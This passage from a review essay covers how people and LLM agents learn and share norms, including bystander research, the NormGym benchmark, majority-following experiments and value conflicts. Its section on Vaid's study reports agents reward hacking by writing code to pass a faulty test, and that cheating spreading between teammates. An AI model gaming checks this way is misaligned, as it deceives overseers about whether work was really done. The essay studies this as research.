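The other tasks gave weaker support. In one, agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Teams again scored lower, by 12 to 17 points with four models but by only 3 with Mythos Preview, which had shown the largest gap on sepsis. Testing, noticing and fixing explained 16 per cent of the average gap. Agents also wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones. Most of the other models showed smaller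 gaps. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave on a new task from how it behaved on an old one.

Naumov and Tao proved a similar result about blame. Suppose agents decide in turn and each knows what the others have done. If no outcome can leave two agents responsible, then at some point one agent must have the power to choose any outcome alone. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start. The US system for passing laws can leave two agents responsible. When the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible because either could have made the bill law. A safety lead who can change any file resembles the agent with the final choice. But the theorem is about who could have prevented an outcome, so it doesn't predict whether agents will test a program.

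### Bystanders among people

Psychologists began studying diffusion of responsibility in the 1960s, after news reports of witnesses who failed to help a murder victim. As *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* recounts, people help less often and more slowly when others are present, which psychologists call the *bystander effect*. This effect may also explain why people ignore emails sent to many recipients, according to *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context*.

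Later research casts doubt on how far the effect extends. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis that found the effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) reports that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did.

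Studies that ask people to imagine an emergency give mixed results. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, participants rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower when there were other witnesses (5.14 versus 5.45), but their willingness to help the victim hardly changed. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* found a bystander effect for two of four ways of helping.

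The older and newer findings can both be right, because the chance that a particular person helps differs from the chance that anyone does. Suppose a lone witness helps 80 per cent of the time, while each of five witnesses helps 40 per cent of the time. If the five decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, so the victim is more likely to receive help than with a lone witness.

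The AI teams did worse than this. Nine agents were less likely than one to test the program or try to fix it, even though action by any one of the nine counted. One likely reason is that witnesses to a street fight can see it, whereas a programmer working on one part of a program may never see the whole program fail. In ordinary teams, an agent noticed the harm in only 27 per cent of runs on the sepsis task and 7 per cent on the news task. Like a street fight, a bed across the corridor is visible to everyone who walks past. But a jammed fire door looks just like a working one, so the night team may not discover it before a fire unless someone has the job of trying the handle.

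## How members come to share a group's norms and values

Suppose the hospital gives Ben the job of checking every night that the fire door opens. He may do it because the supervisor reads the log, because everyone else on the night team does their rounds, or because he has come to think that a fire door ought to open. Someone watching him for a week would see the same behaviour in each case. They could tell the reasons apart only if the supervisor stopped reading the log, his colleagues stopped doing their rounds, or Ben moved to a hospital where nobody cared about fire doors.

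*Compliance* is doing what a norm requires, for whatever reason. *Conformity* is matching what others do because they do it. *Internalisation* is coming to follow a norm or hold a value without outside pressure. An experimenter can measure compliance by watching. To detect conformity, the experimenter must change what the others do and see whether the person changes too. To detect internalisation, the experimenter must remove the others and their sanctions and see whether the behaviour continues. Compliance and conformity can conflict. If the night team props the fire door open and Ben joins in, he conforms to the team but doesn't comply with the rule. *Compliance and Conformity* points out that people could hardly use the roads without conformity, despite its bad reputation in individualistic societies.

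Two classic experiments show the difference between internalisation and conformity. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif sat people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved, when in fact it was still and only seemed to move. They had little to judge by except one another's estimates, and groups converged on a shared range. Members kept to that range when they later judged alone, which is close to internalisation. In the 1950s Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after several people working for him had all given the same wrong answer. Participants could see the right answer for themselves, yet many went along with the group at least some of the time. Far fewer did so when they could write their answers privately, which suggests conformity without internalisation.

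### Socialisation and identification

The sociologist Talcott Parsons proposed *socialisation* as the reason self-interested people keep to norms. In his account, children have long contact with parents and other people who matter to them, and gradually absorb their society's common values until these become part of their personality. They then want to do what the norms require, and feel guilt or shame at the thought of breaking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives three predictions from this theory: norms should change slowly and only through intensive interaction, people's behaviour should match their beliefs about what is right, and someone who has internalised a norm should follow it whatever they expect others to do.

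People often don't act on their beliefs. In the early 1930s, when hostility to Chinese people was widespread in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled the country with a Chinese couple. Hotels and restaurants turned them away only once in about 250 visits. Yet when he later wrote to the same places, more than 90 per cent of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The test was imperfect, since the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, but other studies found similar gaps. People usually acquire their beliefs about honesty in childhood, but these beliefs often don't predict whether they behave honestly. A 1969 study of racial discrimination found that people's behaviour depended mainly on what they thought society expected, and less on what they personally thought right.

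The prediction that norms change slowly is also poorly supported. People learn the norms of a new position fairly easily when they marry or when a student joins the faculty, and strangers can form new norms in a short time. The encyclopedia concludes that Parsons may have described unconditional moral rules but not social norms in general, which seems right.

*Social identity theory* starts from group membership instead of upbringing. The psychologist Henri Tajfel defined a person's social identity as the part of their self-concept that comes from knowing they belong to a group, together with the value and emotion they attach to belonging. John Turner and his colleagues then described how this identity changes behaviour. When something in the situation draws attention to the group, a person begins to see themselves as a typical member and takes on the goals and habits they associate with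 one. Turner and Michael Hogg called this *referent informational influence*. It doesn't require years of contact or any prior belief that the norms are good.

The two theories therefore disagree about a nurse who moves from the children's ward to the emergency department. Parsons would expect her old ways to last and the new ones to take hold slowly. Turner would expect her to adopt the department's ways as soon as she thinks of herself as an emergency nurse, though she might go back to her old ones at a reunion with her former colleagues. The way the hospital pays people could matter too, because a bonus shared equally by the team encourages members to think as a group, while a bonus for individual performance draws attention to how they differ.

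The evidence for identity theory is mixed. Groups cooperate more when they can talk beforehand, which researchers once took to mean that talking creates a shared identity. But Bicchieri and Azi Lev-On found in 2007 that talking helped only when people discussed relevant topics, so it may help because people make promises instead. Experiments that divide participants into rival groups support the theory better, because people become more loyal to their own group and trust the other group less.

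People can join a group without identifying with it. The guards in the BBC prison study had their role from the first day but never agreed on what guards should do. Identity theory can attribute this to weak identification, but it could explain any failure to adopt a norm that way. It makes a testable prediction only if researchers measure identification separately, as the BBC researchers did. The theory also doesn't explain why some group norms, such as dress codes, change faster than others, such as codes of honour.

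### Sanctions, and habits from small groups

People may also learn a norm from sanctions, either by being punished or by seeing others punished. On the simplest version of this view, people comply only to avoid penalties, so they would stop complying when nobody could catch them. James Coleman added that one group often has an interest in getting another to internalise a norm. For example, a hospital needs fewer inspectors if its couriers feel guilty about delaying blood samples. But norms internalised in this way should resist change and closely match behaviour, and the studies of honesty count against Coleman on this point as much as against Parsons.

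Bicchieri offers another explanation of why people follow norms when nobody is watching. They learn cooperative norms in small groups, where others notice cheating and retaliate. They then apply those norms in new encounters as a "default rule", and stop only when following the rule clearly does them more harm than good. Having a default saves them the effort of working out what to do each time. Relying on it also explains why people remain honest in some situations where honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

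Suppose Ana learned to give way on a small ward where everyone else did too, and now works in the main corridor, where only three couriers in ten do. With the payoffs in the original game about giving way, she used to average 2 points per meeting and now averages −0.1. Someone who recalculated would press on from the first day, since that would average 0.9 points, while someone who had fully internalised the norm would never press on. On Bicchieri's account, Ana will keep giving way for a while and then stop.

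| How the member learned the norm | On joining a group with different norms | When nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Socialisation | Changes slowly | Keeps to the norm |
| Identification | Changes quickly | Keeps to the norm while thinking as a member |
| Fear of sanctions | Changes once the penalties are clear | Breaks the norm if it pays |
| Habit from a small group | Keeps the old norm until it clearly costs too much | Keeps to the norm at first |

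These explanations are compatible. Ben could start trying the fire door because the supervisor checks, and keep doing it from habit after the supervisor has left.

### From explicit to implicit norms

Leibo and colleagues, who model a person as something like an LLM agent, explain how a norm can move from deliberate to automatic use. A newly learned explicit norm is a memory that affects what someone does only when the situation brings it to mind. An implicit norm is built into the network that produces behavior by completing patterns, so nobody has to recall it, just as people don't have to recall before each meal that plates are not food. Repetition gradually turns explicit norms into implicit ones, perhaps partly while the brain replays the day's events during sleep.

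On her first morning, a new courier reads that she must stop for red-tagged loads. When she sees a red tag, she recalls the rule and stops. If her phone rings just then, she may not recall the rule and may keep going. After several hundred deliveries, she slows down when she sees red, even during a call.

Explicit and implicit norms should respond differently to distraction and argument. Repeating a string of digits interrupts the train of thought that an explicit norm depends on, but should not affect an implicit norm. People can also talk themselves out of an explicit norm. For example, someone who feels obliged to give to a distant charity may reflect that richer people give nothing and conclude that there is no such duty. According to Leibo and colleagues, implicit norms change through repetition rather than reflection, however good the arguments are. They cite a 2007 experiment in which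 extra mental work removed the effects of people's rationalisations but did not change their moral judgements.

This model can accommodate both quick and slow learning. People often act on March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness, asking what someone like them would do in the circumstances. When the courier takes a new job, her answer changes at once because she is now a different kind of person in a different situation, but her old habits take longer to change. Parsons and the identity theorists may each have been right about a different part of the process.

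Leibo and colleagues' model conflates whether someone can state a norm with whether they need to recall it to follow it. They call a norm "explicit" only if people can put it into words, but an experienced driver who stops at red lights without thinking can still state the rule. Whether people need to recall a norm matters more for internalisation than whether they can state it.

For an LLM agent, the corresponding difference is between instructions and training. An instruction in the prompt acts like an explicit norm, and it influences the model only while it is in the text the model is processing. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues any text, so the effect carries over to later conversations. Leibo and colleagues say that training produces a desired behaviour much more robustly than prompting does. If a cart stops for urgent loads only because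 its prompt tells it to, it complies with the norm but hasn't internalised it, since deleting one line could end the behaviour.

### The dispute with theories of reward

Most formal models of norms, including Bicchieri's utility function, assume that agents assign a number to each outcome and choose the action that gives the highest number on average. The modeller must supply those numbers in advance, and a sanction works by lowering one of them. Leibo and colleagues reject this as a basic account of how people decide. In their theory, a sanction affects behaviour by giving people information about what others expect, as gossip does.

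They also treat calculating costs and benefits as a norm that some communities teach and enforce. Economists learn to do it and may have their papers rejected if they don't. Skilled people in other communities may not make decisions this way. A study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, whose hunting provides most of their community's meat, found that they didn't know some of the trade-offs in designing a bow. Most justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or that the elders had taught them. A reward theorist could reply that copying successful elders is itself a rewarding strategy.

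Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory is simpler because it needs only pattern completion, while reward theories need both a drive to maximise and a list of what each person wants. The claim seems doubtful because a network trained on an enormous amount of text contains far more detail than any utility function, even if nobody wrote that detail by hand.

Leibo and colleagues' comparison with LLMs also gives reward a larger role than their theory suggests. One of the two works they cite on the robustness of training is a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and others, who trained models partly by rewarding answers that people preferred. Reward therefore helped put these standards into the weights, even if the finished model calculates no rewards when it acts. Leibo and colleagues leave open how the network learns, so both kinds of theory could be right if reward explains how members acquire some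 norms and pattern completion explains how those norms work afterwards.

### How a newcomer works out a hidden norm

Before LLM agents, researchers used programs that learned from rewards by trial and error to study how norms spread through sanctions. In 2022, Raphael Köster and others had such agents gather berries, some of which were poisonous with a delayed effect. The agents learned to enforce a taboo on poisonous berries better when their group also had a pointless taboo on harmless ones, apparently because it gave them more practice at enforcement. In 2023, Eugene Vinitsky and others built agents that learned to predict which actions would draw public disapproval, and rewarded them for disapproving of the same things as the rest of their group. In 2024, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan built agents that started with many possible rules and used others' behaviour to judge which were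 likely to be in force.

*NormGym*, from November 2026, uses pointless rules for a different purpose. If a community bans something harmless, a newcomer can't recall the ban from its training and has to learn it on the spot. The benchmark has 50 such norms in four families:

- **Access:** where agents may go, such as which door they must leave by.
- **Procedure:** how or when they may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
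- **Coordination:** how they must queue, for example in a staircase pattern.
- **Allocation:** who gets what, such as which seats each social group may use.

The community occupies a grid laid out as a café, a bank or another public place. Agents can break the norm while doing their errands, but a red cross then appears beside them for one turn. After each of 200 turns, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is. After the last turn, the researchers freeze its answer and give the newcomer a new set of errands. It succeeds only if it finishes them without ever breaking the norm. The table shows success rates, in per cent, in the place where the newcomer learned the norm.

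| | All norms | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 |
| Best human result | 88 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 |

Four smaller models succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. The human figures come from the best performance on each of 25 norms, so an average person would probably do worse. Moving to an unfamiliar layout lowered Opus 5's score only to 51.3 per cent. The models struggled mainly to work out the norm, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than twice as often when it was told the rule.

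The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their beliefs improved most after they received a red cross themselves, less after another agent did, and hardly at all after watching others comply. Most of the progress came in the first 50 turns, although the agents kept breaking norms after that. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It held this belief for 56 turns while other agents made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule without penalty. Since NormGym penalizes every violation, any one of those moves disproved the belief, but the model gave it up only when one of its own moves was penalized. Most human participants said they learned by watching others, or equally from others and from their own mistakes.

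Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge others' actions, then tested it on norms it had not seen. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

NormGym measures an agent's compliance with a norm it has worked out for itself. Conformity doesn't seem to explain the successes. When the researchers gave all the other agents a pointless habit that nobody enforced, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms they tested. The benchmark doesn't test internalisation, because the newcomer's belief is a written note in its prompt. Real newcomers also have a harder task in one respect, because someone who breaks an unwritten rule, such as a new porter,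 may get a frown a week later or no reaction at all.

### Following a majority without a reward

LLM agents will also follow others when there is no norm to learn. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; revised version published in *Science Advances*, August 2026), each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, A or B. At each step, a randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the others' current opinions and picks A or B again. The agents get no reward for agreeing and no instruction to cooperate, as ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* emphasizes.

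For nearly all the models, one formula described the probability that an agent would pick A:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

- m is A's lead, the share of agents who favour A minus the share who favour B.
- β is the *majority force*, which measures how strongly the model follows the majority.
- tanh is a standard function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents favour A, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, an agent picks A 55 per cent of the time, which is less than A's current share of 60 per cent, so A's lead tends to shrink. If β is 2, which is above the dividing line of 1, an agent picks A 69 per cent of the time and the lead tends to grow.

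Complete agreement needs a stronger force in a larger group. With β = 2, an agent who sees everyone else choosing A still picks B about 1.8 per cent of the time. A group of 50 then averages about one dissenter at any moment, so it often agrees completely, but a group of 1,000 averages about 18. The force also weakened in most of the models as groups grew. Llama 3 70B could reliably reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. These models date from 2024, and the more capable ones generally managed larger groups.

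De Marzo and his co-authors compare these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 250 or so relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is weak because the agents had no relationships to maintain and only had to read a list of opinions. People could probably also agree in large groups if everyone could see a running count of the votes.

The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, although the agents' agreement without a reward seems to support Leibo and colleagues' theory. Developers commonly train models to give answers that people like, which tends to make the models agree with their users. Past rewards could therefore have taught the agents to go along with others, even though the experiment didn't reward them for it.

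Conformity can also override an agent's own preferences. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about real issues. They added a bias, h, to the formula, so that βm became β(m + h). Suppose the majority force, β, is 2 and agents choose A 60 per cent of the time when the group is evenly divided. If 95 per cent of the group already favours B, an agent will pick A only about 4 per cent of the time, and the group stays with B. For the same β, the formula implies that the group will leave B if agents would choose A more than about 74 per cent of the time in an evenly divided group.

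In the simulations, groups of agents running on Gemma 3 27B always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, even when nearly all of them started out preferring fossil fuels. On whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, the groups chose gender identity when they started evenly divided. When 90 per cent of agents started out favouring biological sex, the group almost always kept that position. Groups running on this model could get stuck in a position they would not otherwise have chosen on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

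The paper calls these positions "misaligned", meaning only that the group settled on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. Such a position need not be harmful. The experiment also shows that a group's members can conform to a standard for a long time without any of them internalising it. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so an agent taken out of the group would go back to its own preference.

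### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when following teammates means breaking a rule, which was not the case in the majority experiments. Reward hacking is getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for the program required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it.

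Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but a single accepted cheat also raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

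The contrast between 7 and 94 per cent slightly exaggerates the influence of teammates. Agents in teams also read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence alone, 44 per cent of single agents cheated. In a later experiment that held the sentence constant, seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent, which is a better measure of its effect.

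Agents might copy a cheat because they take the "accepted" label as permission or because the record shows them a method that works, and the evidence supports both explanations. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The cheat's authorship mattered less. Every agent copied an accepted cheat attributed to a teammate, and 86 per cent copied the same cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The behaviour passes the test for conformity, since it changed when the teammates' behaviour changed, but loyalty to the team probably explains little of it.

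An honest teammate's warning helped mainly when the system hadn't yet approved the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted".

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and removed the labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions contained a cheat, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

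Vaid then tested whether cheating would continue without the group's example. After the first problem, agents got a new one with an empty record. Among those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record both times. The model's weights had not changed, and the first problem was still part of the conversation, so the agents could draw on it as they would on any other text in their prompt without having internalised the norm. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent, so most of the effect had depended on the conversation.

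Training could change the agents themselves. Vaid cites earlier studies in which models that learned to exploit flawed grading on some tasks went on to do the same on others. If a developer trains the next model on a team's accepted work, including the cheating, the new agents might cheat from the start even in an honest team, and deleting the old team's record would no longer stop them.

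## Acting when personal, group and social values disagree

A cart that follows every courier norm may still have to choose between people who want different things from it. Suppose its owner is paid per trip and values speed, while a ward beside its route values quiet because patients are trying to sleep. Sileno and Zurek propose a model for such choices in which norms determine which actions are acceptable, values rank those actions, and a role contains the rules for weighing values and settling conflicts between norms.

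### How the model chooses an action

For an agent whose role is R = (N, Γ, θ), the model can be written as:

a*(s) ∈ arg max v*(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

- s is the situation, a is a possible action, and a*(s) is the action the agent should choose in that situation.
- N is the role's set of norms.
- Γ is the role's method of combining scores on several values into one, such as a weighted average.
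- v*(s, a) is the combined score that Γ gives to action a.
- θ is the role's method of deciding which norm gives way when norms conflict.
- AR is the *acceptable region*, the actions that the norms allow in each situation once θ has settled any conflicts.
- "arg max" picks out the action with the highest score, or several actions if they tie.

Suppose the cart has three routes, each with a score out of 10 for speed and for quiet.

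| Route | Speed | Quiet | Combined score, equal weights | Combined score, 0.8 on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 |

With equal weights, the cart takes B. If a privacy norm forbids B because it passes a desk where visitors could read patients' names, the cart takes C. With no such norm and a weight of 0.8 on speed, the cart takes A.

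B is the best route for any weight on speed between 1/3 and 5/8, so an owner who would give speed a weight of 0.6 and a ward that would give it 0.5 both choose B. Once the privacy norm removes B, A is best under the owner's weights and C is best under the ward's. By ruling out a compromise, a norm can cause conflict between agents whose different values had led them to the same choice.

The designer also has to choose a default for actions that no norm mentions. If everything not forbidden is acceptable, the cart may enter a newly built corridor. If only explicitly permitted or required actions are acceptable, it has to wait until someone writes a rule that allows it to enter.

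Norms from different sources may together rule out every route, which leaves AR empty. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because Sileno and Zurek count that as a decision too. θ then has to override a norm, for example when this would prevent enough harm. The model treats role conflict the same way, so Ana, as both courier and fire warden, would have a combined role with its own Γ and θ. But Sileno and Zurek call their formalisation a sketch and leave the content of θ open, so it doesn't determine which of her duties comes first.

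### When a group's norms suit a member

The model also measures how well a group's norms fit an agent's own. Suppose the cart's own rules allow it to use the lift, require it to sound an alarm if its brakes fail, and forbid it from entering the waiting room.

| Grade of the group's norms | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly acceptable | Group and agent allow, require and forbid the same actions | The ward has the same three rules |
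| Weakly acceptable | They differ, but the group forbids nothing the agent accepts and requires nothing the agent forbids | The ward lets carts into the waiting room |
| Weakly unacceptable | The group forbids something the agent accepts, or requires something the agent forbids, but forbids nothing the agent requires | The ward bans carts from the lift |
| Strongly unacceptable | The group forbids something the agent requires | The ward bans alarms |

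The third grade covers too much. It applies both to a ward that bans carts from the lift and to one that orders them into the waiting room, where their own rules forbid them to go. An order to do something wrong seems at least as bad as a ban on doing one's duty, but only the ban gets the worst grade.

The model tests whether an agent endorses an obligation separately from whether it complies. The agent sets a minimum for each value. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required action meets every minimum, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. An agent that wants at least 5 for both speed and quiet would find an order to take B strongly acceptable and an order to take C only weakly acceptable, but it might obey both.

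### Who may set the weights?

Because Γ belongs to the role, whoever defines the role sets the weights. For couriers, that would be the hospital, but others can influence the weights less openly. The owner may write the cart's software, and if the cart runs on an LLM, the model's developer has already shaped its priorities. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) compared a base model, which favoured shareholders, with a version trained to follow instructions, which favoured customers and employees. An update could therefore change the weights without anyone at the hospital deciding to.

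*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people could bargain over the weights, and that equal weight for everyone's welfare is a reasonable default. This differs from weighting each value equally. If 20 patients care only about quiet and one owner cares only about speed, speed gets a weight of 1/21 and C wins. The answer may change again if some patients are waiting for the medicine on the cart.

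*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses the possibility that people who can't agree on values can still agree on a procedure. For example, the owner and the ward might let the hospital set the weights if it hears both sides and publishes its decision. This seems fairer than letting the owner set them, because the owner doesn't have to sleep beside the corridor.

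### Four policies for conflict

If the parties cannot agree on weights, they need another way to decide whose value prevails, and the method they choose could determine which route the cart takes. If the value with the wider scope prevails, the ward's preference for quiet outranks the owner's preference for speed, and the cart takes route C. If the owner may decide within limits, the cart takes route A unless the noise would do serious harm. Bargaining could lead to route B, and a person asked to decide could choose any of the three.

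Letting a wider group's values prevail makes most sense when no narrower group can solve the problem. For example, if agents for well-resourced users keep taking all the appointment slots, none of those users gains by holding back. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that the booking platform can impose caps or a priority queue. This supports the nested levels of Zeng and colleagues, in which wider values constrain narrower ones.

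The danger is that wider authority tends to grow. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how local bodies give more powers to a higher body that has performed well, and how a crisis lets the higher body exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards. If the higher body were an AI system more capable than any local institution, it could justify taking over almost anything. The paper argues in response that communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even when the results are worse, because taking part in decisions is valuable in itself.

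That answer is also a good argument for letting the narrower scope prevail within limits. Levine and colleagues want agents to be "reasonably steerable". A user could direct an agent, but not to do others severe or permanent harm, or to stop other people's agents from achieving their goals. Under this policy, a ward could ban carts after ten at night. But if every ward did so, no medicine would arrive by cart after ten, even though no single ban had done serious harm.

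People may also disagree about whether a limit applies. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) tests LLM agents in regulated industries when an instruction to keep a matter inside the organisation conflicts with their training to protect the public. The paper holds that no single behaviour is correct, since the organisation may want compliance and regulators may want a report. This view is plausible for a minor breach, but much less so when silence would leave people in danger.

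Bargaining has the advantage that no party can simply impose its view. Levine and colleagues measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement x by the *Nash product*:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Each Δuᵢ(x) is what party i gains from x compared with having no agreement. Suppose that without a deal the ward shuts the cart out and a porter carries the load, which scores 3 for speed and 6 for quiet. The ward would refuse A, because it scores only 2 for quiet. B brings gains of 3 and 1, so its product is 3. C brings gains of 1 and 2, so its product is 2, and the parties settle on B. Bargaining favours the party with the better fallback. If porters were so busy that the fallback scored only 1 for speed, B's product would be 5 and C's would be 6, so the owner would end up with the slower route.

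Bargaining also favours whoever has the better negotiator. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and struck 186 deals in the market whose deals were honoured. In two parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage.

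*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes giving agents equal starting budgets to bid for shared resources. But everyone in Project Deal started with $100, and the weaker agents still did worse. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions other remedies, such as a baseline service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but suggests the problem won't be easy to solve.

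Real negotiation is also slow, so Levine and colleagues suggest that AI systems simulate it, but only when a simple rule is likely to fail. They tested this on 240 cases, such as whether to open a collaborator's protected file when nobody can reach the collaborator. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models that relied on rules often got these wrong, while models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most text. Models that first chose between the two methods came in between. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using simulated agreement as the standard, so the high scores don't show that the people affected would have agreed.

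The remaining policy is to refer the conflict to a person. Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, describe agents that each defend a different position and talk directly to one another, because a central coordinator might favour one view. Without a coordinator, the agents might never agree, so the system measures how far apart they are and nudges them towards compromise if they stall. If they still disagree, it shows their positions to the user, who decides. Pesare and colleagues illustrate the design with examples but don't test it.

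A person can notice an option that the agents missed and can answer for the decision afterwards. But a nurse who had to decide for 30 carts a night might start approving whatever they suggested. The choice of person also matters, because the ward's nurse would probably favour quiet, while the owner's fleet manager would probably favour speed. Referral therefore suits rare and serious conflicts best. A hospital could protect privacy everywhere, let owners and wards negotiate routes within that limit, and call a nurse only when no acceptable route remains.

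### Changing the norms or the values

If the same conflict recurs every night, the hospital may need to change its norms, or the people involved may need to reconsider their values. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, study systems of people, organisations and their software agents. Such a system is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its norms align with its members' values. This differs from an equilibrium in game theory, where everyone might follow a norm they dislike.

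Ajmeri and colleagues list six kinds of misalignment.

| What fails to match | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Someone gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it |
| A person's action and a social norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask during a pandemic |
| A person's values and a social norm | A vaccination mandate covers someone who objects to it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
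| A social norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement outlasts the pandemic |
| A social norm and how people behave | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Two processes could reduce these mismatches. In *norm revision*, the organisation changes its rules. The hospital might find that couriers keep breaking a rule about routes, work out which of their values the rule frustrates, and consult them about alternatives. In *value reflection*, members reconsider how they rank their values, or become aware of a ranking they had never stated. A cart's software might ask its owner whether saving two minutes is worth waking the patients on a ward. Ajmeri and colleagues think a system needs both processes. If only the organisation adapts, it may keep changing its rules to meet short-lived demands, and if members never reconsider their values, it may have to write ever more rigid or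 complicated rules.

They also propose two tipping points. At the first, a change in values triggers a revision of norms. This might happen when members lose confidence that the organisation can protect something they care about, such as security, and stop following its rules. At the second, a norm produces a lasting change in values. Porters who have kept quiet hours for years, for instance, may come to care about patients' sleep. An organisation that knew it was approaching the first point could revise a norm before people abandoned it.

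This is an untested research agenda from a "Blue Sky Ideas" conference track, with no experiment, no formula for misalignment and no estimate of either tipping point. Measurement would be difficult because perfect compliance can come from fear as well as from internalisation. Alignment is also not always good, since a hospital could reach value-norm equilibrium by persuading its staff that privacy doesn't matter. As a partial safeguard, Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to preserve autonomy and pluralism, and they accept that some disobedience may be desirable.

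### One agent for everyone, or one each?

So far, a single cart has weighed everyone's values. If each user sends a separate agent, perhaps nobody will do the weighing. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios, using up to five models in each of four simulated settings:

- Researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing.
- Programmers share a queue for adding code before a deadline.
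- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, where each booking displaces a routine patient.
- Groups place a shared food order or make a shared booking.

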